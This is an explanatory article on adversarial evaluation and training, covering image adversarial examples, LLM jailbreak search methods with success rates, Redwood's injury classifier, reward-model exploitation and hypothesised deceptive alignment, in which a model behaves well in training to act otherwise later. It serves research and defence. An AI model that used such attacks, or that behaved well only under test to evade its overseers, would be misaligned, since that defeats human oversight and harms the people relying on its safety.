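# Adversarial evaluation and adversarial training for near-term reliability and long-term alignment

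## What adversarial evaluation and adversarial training are

Adversarial evaluation tests a machine-learning model on inputs chosen to make it fail, instead of on a random sample. Adversarial training also updates the model so that it no longer fails on those inputs. The adversary, which searches for these inputs, can be a person, an algorithm or another model. A red team is a group of people or models assigned to make a system fail before others do. These methods come from work on spam filters and image classifiers. Developers now apply them to language models, partly to make current products reliable and partly in the hope of preventing catastrophes from more capable systems later.

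### Average case and worst case

Write $x$ for an input, say a photograph, and $y$ for the right answer. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and $L(\theta,x,y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest expected loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

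Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the examples come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each kind of input counts in proportion to its frequency, so a terrible answer on a one-in-a-million input adds very little to the average. If no such input occurs in the training data, nothing pushes the parameters to correct the answer.

A random test set has the same blind spot because it is drawn from the same distribution. If a model fails on one in 100,000 typical inputs, a test set of 10,000 random inputs will contain no failures about nine times in ten, and the model will get a perfect score. That score is a fair estimate of average performance, but the model's worst-case performance, meaning how badly it does on the worst input allowed, can still be awful. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why such failures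 survive training. The inputs in deployment may differ from the training inputs, because the world has changed or because somebody is attacking the model. Or the failure may occur on the usual kind of input but be too rare to have come up in training.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers worried about attackers well before the current generation of neural networks. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2004 on getting spam past a filter. The subject got most of its vocabulary from a discovery that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly and used an optimiser to find the smallest change $r$ that would make the network output a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping $x+r$ a valid image. This worked for every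 image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one assorted set "ostrich" after the photographs were altered this way. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

For testing, the most important result from Szegedy and colleagues is their comparison of optimised changes with random noise. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. The researchers described the failures as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling around a given image rarely hits.

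Some adversarial examples made for one network also fool others, which suggests that they are not just quirks of a single network. For two small digit classifiers of different sizes, examples made for the larger one fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and examples made for the smaller one fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise stronger than the adversarial changes caused no errors in either classifier.

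The same paper reports an early trial of adversarial training. The researchers trained a small digit classifier on data that included a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples. Its test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. The test used ordinary images, so the result is evidence of better average accuracy but doesn't show how well the network would have resisted a new attack.

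### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that one can check by hand. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, and the sign of the total decides the class:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Take 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and an image whose score is +3. The adversary may change every input by at most 0.05. The most damaging choice lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. Every one of these moves takes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 off the score, and there are a thousand of them:

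$$\varepsilon \, m \, n = 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 1000 = 5$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, $m$ the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. The score goes from +3 to −2 and the class flips, although no single input has moved by more than 0.05. With ten inputs the same attack would have shifted the score by only 0.05. The damage grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has many thousands.

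If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the increases and decreases mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Flipping the class takes a shift of more than 3, or about nineteen standard deviations, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of that is below one in $10^{78}$. No feasible amount of random sampling would find this failure, although a directed search finds it in a single step.

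A neural network is not one weighted sum, but its gradient can stand in for the weights, since the gradient gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change to each input. Goodfellow and his co-authors turned this into the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

A type of network that misread about 1% of ordinary test digits misread 89.4% of attacked ones. Training such a network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on attacked digits, with attacks continually recomputed against the current parameters, reduced its error on attacked digits to 17.9%. In two control versions, training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% and 90.4%, so the gain came almost entirely from searching for the damaging direction rather than from exposure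 to noisy inputs. When the adversarially trained network did misread an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

The linear explanation has fared less well as a theory of neural networks. It assumes that a network behaves as one linear function along the line from an image to its attacked version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that this line crossed many separate linear pieces, and typically more than a line in a random direction did. The arithmetic above remains exact for linear classifiers, and the attack works on neural networks whatever the correct explanation is.

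### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula, which is still the usual starting point:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the adversary may make, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The objective is to find the parameters that give the smallest average loss after an adversary has altered each example in the most damaging way $\mathcal{S}$ allows.

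The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, which holds the parameters fixed and searches for the $\delta$ with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient-sign steps and moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves $\mathcal{S}$. The minimisation outside is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs, keeping those inputs fixed and their original labels unchanged. The two have to alternate because each parameter update changes which inputs raise the loss most.

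If the loss were small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack could succeed. This guarantee makes the formula very attractive, but in practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent finds a high loss without proving that it is the highest. The researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very close together. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist. The formula also takes an expectation over the maximum, so it averages the worst cases near typical inputs and guarantees nothing about inputs far from all of them.

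Against the strongest attacks tested, the best network of 2017 kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training had substantially improved robustness, but the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked photographs. Rando and colleagues still call robustness to small bounded changes largely unsolved, even though they describe it as a toy version of the problem.

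### Restricted and unrestricted adversaries

Much of the literature uses "adversarial example" narrowly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, defines it as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broader definition, any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. They classify adversaries by how freely they can choose inputs. The most restricted may make only changes that a human could not detect. Some may change an image visibly if they preserve its content, others may submit any input that looks genuine, and others may submit any input that carries some required content. An unrestricted adversary may use any input.

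They complained that real attackers seldom face the small-change rule. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, can crop the picture or add a wide border to try to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, since viewers will accept these changes as long as the fight stays watchable. A network trained to withstand tiny pixel changes may offer no protection here. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) note in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that such a network may not withstand even a small rotation.

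The small-change rule is useful, though, because it lets a computer score attacks. An imperceptibly altered image of a cat still shows a cat, so it keeps the original's label. Without the rule, the original label may no longer apply. Brown and his co-authors faced this problem when they designed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle, and a defence lost after one confident mistake. They needed human judges to agree unanimously on what each submitted image showed. They also had to stop defenders from winning by never answering, so a model could decline to answer on attacked images but had to get 80% of a private set of clean ones right.

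### When the model produces text

Both difficulties are normal with language models. In image classification the correct answer depends on the input, so an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog achieves nothing, because "dog" is then the correct answer. A chatbot's developer, however, wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever the prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) expresses this with a function $h$ that equals 1 for harmful text and 0 for everything else. The prompt then matters only as a possible trigger, so it doesn't need to stay close to any other prompt. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, can be of any length and in any style. Some jailbreaks are quite ordinary. The paper starts from the observation that adversarially trained models still complied with harmful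 requests when they were put in the past tense or translated into another language.

Nobody has a formula for $h$. Testers commonly use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues list problems with this. Some of these judges count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. An attacker can also fool the judge. A defence built on a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing what the judge misses. Human judges who are not experts cannot easily tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that an evaluator has to compare distributions of responses, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, whereas an image classifier gives one label.

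A model can also avoid producing harmful text by refusing every request, but then it is useless. Training for robustness often makes a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, so a tester has to measure usefulness alongside safety.

### High stakes, malign failures and deceptive alignment

In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can be catastrophic, so even rare failures matter and good average performance is not enough. Ziegler and colleagues contrast this with a low-stakes setting, where no single action is catastrophic. The essay *low stakes alignment* gives a more exact definition, in which stakes are low if we care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

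Failures can also be benign or malign. A benign failure comes from lack of ability, as when a model misreads a command and deletes a hospital's records. It can still do enormous damage. In a malign failure, the model uses its abilities to cause a bad outcome, for instance by copying the records out of the hospital's system and hiding the evidence. The distinction is not always clear.

Deceptive alignment is a hypothesised case in which a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a robot that is meant to go to corner A but has acquired the goal of reaching corner B. The robot gets five runs, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B in the first run, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both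 training runs, its training record shows no errors and it can reach B in the remaining three.

### The loop

Put together, evaluation and training form a cycle:

1. Define a failure. Somebody decides which outputs count and who or what will judge them.
2. Search. The adversary looks for inputs that produce such outputs.
3. Estimate. The adversary picked its inputs on purpose, so the share of failures among them is not the rate in ordinary use, and that rate needs a calculation of its own.
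4. Train. The failures go into the training data with the right answers attached, and an update changes the parameters.
5. Search again, against the updated model. Repeating the old attacks would show only that the model has learned those. The informative test is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to beat.

After each new failure, the developer trains the model again. When a search finds nothing, the developer has to decide whether the failures are gone or the adversary was too weak to find them.

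## Why one method is defended on near-term and long-term grounds

Developers who want reliable products and researchers who fear a catastrophe from future AI systems often recommend the same loop of searching for failures and training on them. The argument that one line of work can serve both has four premises:

1. Deployed models meet rare inputs and hostile users, so a model with a good average can still fail badly in use.
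2. A more capable model might behave well throughout training and then do something catastrophic in a situation that training never contained.
3. Both are failures of worst-case performance.
4. Tools, teams and know-how that people build against one of them will therefore help against the other.

Few people dispute the first premise. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR AI reported that it knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

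The second premise is the hypothesis that a model could perform well on the training distribution but still behave "unacceptably" on some input in deployment, as described in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay from research at OpenAI. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the underlying problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI must turn down catastrophically dangerous options, but nobody can safely test whether it will, because the test would require giving it a real chance to do something like seize its own servers.

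The third premise follows from the definitions, so it proves little. A bridge that collapses in a once-a-century flood and a night watchman who steals when the building is empty both do fine on average and terribly in the worst case, but an engineer who is good at finding weak bridges may not know how to catch the watchman. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, and most of the dispute is about how much carries over from one kind of failure to the other.

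### Worst-case performance as an obstacle to alignment

Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and later the Alignment Research Center, made the long-term case in 2018. He was asking whether "prosaic" alignment, the alignment of systems built with roughly today's methods, could work. He thought the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons prosaic alignment might prove impossible, if the empirical facts were also unfavourable.

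He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. In his view, they are like security vulnerabilities, which create openings for attackers but don't push the world in any consistent direction. Malign failures consistently push the world away from human values and towards whatever goal the failing system pursues, and they are dangerous even without other destructive technology. He also thought they were rarer and might be avoidable altogether.

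Part of Christiano's optimism came from the overseer, the person or system that judges the model's outputs. An overseer much smarter than the model could plausibly recognise a malign output when shown one. Training can then aim for a model that never produces an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophic. Christiano hoped to get such an overseer through amplification, in which a judge becomes stronger by asking questions of copies of itself.

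Christiano had another reason, based on how models acquire abilities. Gradient descent makes a part of a network competent only by exercising it on training data, so a part that never does anything in training can't be intelligent. Because a malign failure needs intelligence, it must use machinery that already runs during training, under conditions that happen to keep it harmless, and someone who looks inside the model might find that machinery. One reader took this to mean that a model could not act intelligently outside its training distribution. Christiano replied that he was claiming only that the intelligent parts must do *something* on that distribution. He warned that the whole discussion was subtle and easy to get wrong.

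He also admitted that benign failures can turn into malign ones. A system might guess what a person wants and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the guess. If the guess is even slightly wrong, the system applies its full ability to something the person doesn't want. He hoped that building systems to accept correction, rather than act optimally on a guess, would sharpen the distinction between benign and malign failures, but he called that hope highly speculative.

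Christiano concentrated on malign failures partly because he thought preventing benign ones was hopeless in the worst case. He also doubted that any adversary could find every failure that could occur naturally. But most failures that product teams find today are benign, so anyone who defends present-day adversarial work on long-term grounds has to explain what practice on benign failures contributes to long-term alignment.

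### Practising before the stakes are high

Christiano gave his answer in 2021, when discussing a project at Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded that year. Redwood wanted a language model to continue short snippets of fiction without any character getting hurt. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* illustrates the task with a villain who raises his gun and fires. In an acceptable continuation, the narrator dodges just in time. The project used 4,300 fan-fiction stories.

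In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, Christiano disclosed that he might be biased because he had proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board. He saw two main drivers of alignment risk. An AI may be so clever that people cannot tell it has done something terrible until it is too late. Or it may seem nice while humans are in control and turn on them once it is deployed or too capable to correct.

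He considered adversarial training one of the main concrete candidates for preventing the treacherous turn. The developer runs the model on many simulated situations that look like real chances to kill people and take their property. If the model tries something terrible, nobody gets hurt, and the developer updates its parameters. This works only if somebody can recognise the attempt as terrible, so the plan depends on a solution to the oversight problem.

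Christiano was less sure about training on failures than about searching for them. A developer who trains on every failure risks overfitting, where the model learns those cases and little else. Some failures may be better handled another way. But he thought the developer should want to see the failures either way, because otherwise nobody would know there was a problem.

In the long run, he wanted every leading laboratory to have a large "adversarial evaluation department". Its staff would try extremely hard to find inputs on which a powerful model deliberately causes harm, undermines safety measures or hides its capabilities. They could invent implausible situations and switch off the safeguards that would stop the model in practice. They would also test versions of the model during training, since really powerful models won't have a clear line between development and deployment. Somebody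 would check the department itself by planting artificial problems and seeing whether its methods detected them.

Christiano's main practical reason for starting early was that such departments would have to grow quickly as AI became more dangerous. He expected things to go much better if experienced teams already existed than if companies tried to assemble them in a crisis. It takes years to develop methods and to learn what good work looks like. When a reader asked whether anything like this could exist within ten years, Christiano thought it pretty realistic that leading laboratories would have teams of 20 or more full-time people, and possibly much larger ones if the work proved useful.

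Part of this has happened. Daniel Filan's 2024 interview *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* introduces Hubinger as the head of an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, three years into Christiano's ten-year period. Redwood's history is less encouraging. Daniel Ziegler, whom Filan interviewed in *17 - Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, led its adversarial training team in 2022. By 2023, outside critics understood that Redwood had largely dropped the project. Individuals can take what they learned to other jobs, but a disbanded team can't be scaled up later.

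Christiano acknowledged that even a good red team can miss trouble caused by a deceptive model, if the model is much smarter than the team and all its trustworthy helpers and acts too subtly for them to notice. That brings back the oversight problem, which he said took up nearly all of his time.

### How close the analogy is

Christiano thought that finding stories in which a filter misses an obvious injury was a surprisingly good analogy for finding situations in which an AI would kill everyone. In both cases, the model's task is extremely easy in one sense, because it needs to learn very little new about the world to tell right from wrong. The task is hard because ordinary training gives poor reliability on rare inputs.

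The required reliability is similar too. Christiano wrote that Redwood wanted its filter to catch violent continuations with as many nines of reliability as possible, "more like 10-30 than 99.99%". Ten nines would mean one miss in ten billion. Techniques that seem adequate for lowering a failure rate may need big changes to eliminate failures entirely. To make this feasible, Redwood allowed many false alarms, because most text is obviously safe and being cautious about the rest does little harm. Christiano expected a similar trade-off to be acceptable with dangerous models.

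The analogy fails on motive, because a model that writes an injury into a story is making what Christiano called an "honest mistake" rather than waiting until it can do something treacherous. He estimated that, at this early stage, the difference made the project closer to 2 times less useful than 100 times less useful. He thought some of the gap would close because Redwood's human adversaries were using machine-learning tools that would improve along with the models.

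That factor of two is a judgement by somebody with a stake in the project, and no experiment supports it. It makes sense if most of the value lies in learning how to run the search, including which tools speed people up, how to label borderline cases, and when to stop. Someone who thinks the future problem is difficult only because of the model's motive would put the figure much closer to 100.

To choose projects, Redwood's staff imagined that they or their colleagues were working in the safety department of an organisation developing transformative AI, and asked which earlier research would help them most. As a rule of thumb, they looked for problems that were analogous to the ones they expected in the future but that they could study with current technology. The injury task was as easy and clearly defined as they could make it while still requiring human judges.

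Redwood's staff simplified the alignment problem in separate ways, for instance by studying rare catastrophes on tasks that people can judge easily. The rule also relies on their assumption that if techniques greatly reduced the risk in each simplified setting, somebody could combine them to reduce it in the general one. One defender of the project acknowledged that adversarial training based on human ingenuity would not ensure good behaviour from superhuman models, but wrote that getting good at the manual version was plausibly a prerequisite for research on methods that might.

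Redwood also said that work chosen by this rule may be fairly different from the work that would most help current systems. This is an important limit on the argument that one method serves both purposes. Few people need a filter that removes injuries from spy stories, and a product team that set its priorities by customer complaints would have picked another project and learned different things from it. On Redwood's view, the two purposes share skills and methods, but the best project for one may be mediocre for the other.

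### Vulnerable supervisors

FAR AI's long-term argument applies even if no model is treacherous. Most plans for aligning a powerful model use other models to score its outputs during training or to inspect it afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of gibberish, training will tend to find that gibberish, as an adversary would, even if nobody plans an attack.

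In this way, a helper's ordinary mistake from lack of ability can produce a main model with bad aims. This links benign failures to long-term risk more strongly than an analogy would, because the helper's flaw would help cause the catastrophe.

FAR AI cites its own work on Go to show that even very capable helpers may not be robust without special effort. Its researchers trained an attacking program against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. KataGo plays better the more positions it examines before a move, and it is already strongly superhuman at 2,048. An improved attacker still won 76% of games when KataGo examined ten million. Go is a single game, but the researchers chose it because they expected Go programs, which are built to withstand an opponent, to be unusually hard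 to exploit.

FAR AI then rated several alignment plans by how much ability and incentive the main model would have to exploit its helper. It presents the ratings as subjective.

| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores the main model in training | Medium | High | High |
| Models that help people judge work too hard to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
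| Model trained to imitate human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation-trained model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool, including adversarial testing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Adversarial testing rates fairly well as long as the developer only tests. If the developer changes the training process after each failed test and tries again, this creates some pressure toward models that fool the tester. That pressure is strongest when the developer trains directly on the tester's findings, which may produce a model that satisfies the tester without being any safer.

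Some readers rejected the argument as it applies to RLHF. One pointed out that developers keep collecting human feedback during training, so the reward model only has to be right about the outputs the main model currently produces. When the main model finds a flaw in the reward model, people see the bad results and correct them. On this view, poor robustness means that developers need more feedback, but larger models seem to need less. The same reader thought that a main model exploiting its reward model would mostly do poor work, and that companies would notice early enough to fix the problem.

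A defender of the essay replied that the extra work could be enormous if people had to correct nearly every trick one by one. He saw no reason to expect RLHF corrections to work better than deliberate adversarial training, which had left models vulnerable. He also worried that once training had rewarded a harmful tendency, a later correction might only make it harder to detect instead of removing it. Both sides accepted that the scheme needs people who can tell good outputs from bad ones. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks that people can no longer judge unaided.

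FAR AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI, 45% that they would solve it only afterwards, and 35% that they never would. By "solve" it meant only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to catastrophic effect. It was therefore most enthusiastic about arrangements that still work when one helper fails, such as using several independent helpers of different kinds and preventing the main model from querying the helpers that inspect it.

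Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan has a similar structure. To address misalignment, it lists amplified oversight and robust training, which includes adversarial training, as measures that could help produce an aligned model. It adds monitoring and access control as a second line of defence, to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway.

### A decade of modest results

A public critique of Redwood in 2023 called the failure of its adversarial training project "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade on defences against adversarial examples, yet the best known accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, was still below 50% when an attacker could make barely perceptible changes. Redwood had chosen an unrestricted adversary, which is even harder to defend against. The critics' main objection was that Redwood should have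 studied the earlier attempts more closely and brought some new idea to the problem, not that it had chosen the wrong problem.

FAR AI's figures support its pessimism. A leading defence from 2022 could guarantee 54.6% accuracy against every change of a certain size, which was too small for people to see. Ten years earlier, AlexNet had reached 62% accuracy on unaltered photographs.

One researcher whom the critics had mentioned replied that the critics' way of judging output would make any ambitious research programme look bad, especially early on. This is a fair point, but it would excuse almost any failure. A better reply is that the long-term problem may require less than the image benchmarks do. FAR AI gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing, and, by mistake, +3 for circling the block when an attacker has put stickers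 on the road signs. The attack works, but at worst it wastes time, so a developer who needs only to rule out crashes can leave the flaw unfixed.

Redwood Research tried something like this easier version and missed its target. In the retrospective *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, its staff wrote that they thought success would have been the first demonstration of a deep-learning system avoiding a hard-to-formalise catastrophe with ultra-high reliability. Instead, failures turned up in random samples. The staff judged that the project had taught them something but had "produced much less alignment progress" than they had hoped. They also cautioned that this does not prove the method cannot work, since poor choices in the training process might explain the result.

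The record is strong evidence against the hope that adversarial training will remove every serious failure, but much weaker evidence against adversarial evaluation. An attacker who keeps succeeding has learned how to find failures, the skill Christiano wanted laboratories to practise.

### Safer models or better products

Another objection in the exchange over Redwood was that its work might be indistinguishable from ordinary product research. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere had already asked people to search for texts that fooled language models and then trained on the results. One critic asked whether this earlier work also counted as alignment research if Redwood's did. A defender of Redwood answered "Of course!", though he did not think the projects had identical goals. The critic agreed that Redwood had not simply duplicated the earlier work. As he remembered it, Redwood differed mainly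 in starting from an easier task and pursuing higher reliability on it.

The critic's question came from a more serious worry that the work might mainly make models more capable, and so bring dangerous systems closer at least as fast as it made them safe. He wanted experiments to show that a line of research improves safety more than general ability, and suggested measuring its effect on each. In his opinion, interpretability work passed this test because it had not noticeably raised general capabilities.

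The defender found this standard too strict. They argued that people will need to be good at finding situations in which a model behaves badly, and at understanding the effects of training on them. This skill will not obviously improve just because models do. The defender therefore thought researchers should practise it, on the common-sense view that people tend to get better at what they practise. The critic replied that common sense is a poor guide to deep learning, where results are often unintelligible even in hindsight.

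The defender and the critic were partly talking about different things. The defender's claim was about people and institutions, and people almost certainly get better at searching for failures by doing it. The critic's claim was about models, where the evidence is mixed. FAR AI concedes that making a model more capable in general may be one of the easiest ways to make it more robust. It proposes that safety researchers aim to close the gap between average and worst-case performance. By that measure, a method that raised both equally would count as an ordinary product improvement.

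### Honest mistakes and hidden intentions

The strongest objection to the fourth premise is that correcting errors of ability may teach developers very little about intent. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes how hard it is to tell whether an intelligent agent is "behaving well" or only "appearing to behave well", and calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after doping in professional cycling. A filter that misses an injury makes the same mistake whether or not anyone is testing it, but a deceptive model might behave differently during the test. Experimenters now look for such concealment directly.

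Redwood had planned to get closer to intent by focusing on failures where the model probably knew the right answer. One participant in the exchange gave the example "his mitochondria were liberated". Recognizing that this phrase implies an injury takes some knowledge of biology, so a model that misses it may just be ignorant. Redwood would have accepted such misses and tried to eliminate the others, but the two kinds were hard to tell apart in practice. If researchers can't reliably separate ignorance from a failure to do what the model knows people want, even in short stories, they will find it harder in a system that has reasons to hide the difference.

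Christiano's broader reply is that researchers can study bad intent before it becomes dangerous. If deceptive alignment is going to be a real problem, he thought it more likely than not that they could study it in the laboratory in advance and measure whether their remedies worked. Hubinger's team at Anthropic takes this approach with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because the most important practice for the long term is then on deliberately misaligned models, and ordinary product testing provides little of that.

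FAR AI has a separate answer. It fears that a highly capable main model will cause a catastrophe by exploiting flaws in an aligned helper, such as a reward model or another supervisor. On that view, removing unintentional errors from these supervisors is useful even if it teaches us nothing about deception.

### Whether companies would pay for it anyway

If adversarial work improves products, companies have a reason to fund it, so money from people worried about catastrophe might do more good elsewhere. FAR AI partly agrees. It describes robustness as a crowded field with modest progress, and advises people who want to reduce long-term risk to be selective about projects in it.

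But commercial incentives may arrive late. FAR AI wrote in 2023 that people were mostly not yet losing large sums to attacks on AI systems. It expected spending to reach the level of today's whole information-security budget, or even a nation's defence budget, once much of the world economy depended on vulnerable models. By then developers might already have used vulnerable helper models to train the systems that matter most. Christiano expected laboratories to be receptive to adversarial evaluation teams if AI became as exciting as his questioner predicted. He thought the main question was whether people who cared about safety would get good at the work, recruit and train others, and make the case for it inside a fast-growing company.

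Incentives also affect which failures people look for. A company gains from fixing failures on inputs that its customers or attackers will send. It gains much less from studying what a model would do with its safeguards off, in an elaborate fictional world where it appears to have a real chance of taking control. Christiano's departments would also look for failures in that setting, which is the part of their work that a company is least likely to fund for commercial reasons alone.

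## How testers search for inputs that make a model fail

Any search for failures needs an adversary that picks inputs and a judge that scores what comes back. Write $J(x,y)$ for the judge's score when a model with parameters $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, where a higher score means worse behaviour. The adversary tries to solve

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(x,y)\big]$$

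The average is over the model's possible responses to the prompt. Nobody can try every prompt. Language models read and write word fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of just 20 tokens. Adversaries differ mainly in how they choose what to try next, and each kind misses failures that another would find.

### People and language models as test writers

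A human red team starts with a description of what the model must not do and tries whatever its members can think of. They follow hunches rather than optimising an explicit quantity, and they may notice strange behaviour that the description didn't cover. They produce a fairly small set of readable prompts, often with a plausible explanation of why each one worked.

People are slow, though, even with tools like the one that suggested rewordings to Redwood's testers. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an auditing tool of that name, warns that a team that can test only a few behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. People also rarely try strings that nobody would naturally write.

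A language model can write far more tests than human testers can. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) as an example. In the simplest form, the tester asks one model for a certain kind of prompt, sends the resulting prompts to the target model, and has a judge pick out the bad responses. This version relies on the number of prompts and involves no optimisation.

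A more directed version uses earlier results to guide the next attempt. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Risk Under Pressure*. Their attacker model receives its last prompt, the target's response and the judge's verdict, then writes a new prompt. Within ten attempts, it got a 7-billion-parameter model to comply with 97% of the 200 harmful requests in a standard benchmark.

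In 2025, Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations once a person had supplied one. A tester who relies on an attacker model may therefore get many versions of the same idea.

### Gradient search over tokens

An adversary with the target's weights can use gradients, as attackers do with image classifiers. But tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly the way pixels can, so the adversary uses the gradient only to estimate which token substitutions would lower a loss. The adversary then tries a batch of these substitutions, keeps the best and repeats.

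The loss usually measures how improbable the model finds some chosen opening of a compliant answer. If $t$ is that opening, $x$ the request and $s$ the string that the search may alter, the problem is

$$\min_s \; -\log p_\theta(t \mid x, s)$$

This replaces the judge with an objective that has a gradient. But the objective is a proxy. A model can begin by agreeing and then produce nothing harmful, so a judge still has to score the complete response.

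Gradient search often produces an unreadable string that exploits a quirk of one network. Hu and colleagues call such prompts model-specific, meaning that they are likely to trigger harmful text in the model they were made for but unlikely to do so across language models in general. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that strings optimised on one model worked on another for only 15% of the harmful requests tested. Gradient search can also miss ordinary phrasings that would work on many models.

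Gradient search also takes more computation. To succeed on half the requests, it needed about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per request against the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 39 trillion for the attacker model and 23 trillion for an attack that puts each request in one of eight stock disguises, chosen at random. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a success rate after a fixed number of attempts hides this difference because it counts every attempt equally, however much computation each one takes. Security engineers instead ask how much work a break-in takes.

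Their results also show how much a model's apparent safety can depend on the attack used to test it. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten attempts, according to a judge model.

| Target | Gradient search | Attacker model | Stock disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 36% | 98% | 86% |
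| Qwen3, 4 billion, after extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Testers would call the safety training a clear improvement if they used only the attacker model, but would conclude that it had made the model much easier to break if they used only gradient search.

### Success and variety

Instead of searching for one prompt at a time, a developer can train a tester by reinforcement learning to write prompts that work. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful behaviours specified in advance, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. The search now adjusts the tester's own parameters $\phi$, and the judge's score serves as the reward:

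$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi,\; y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(x,y)\big]$$

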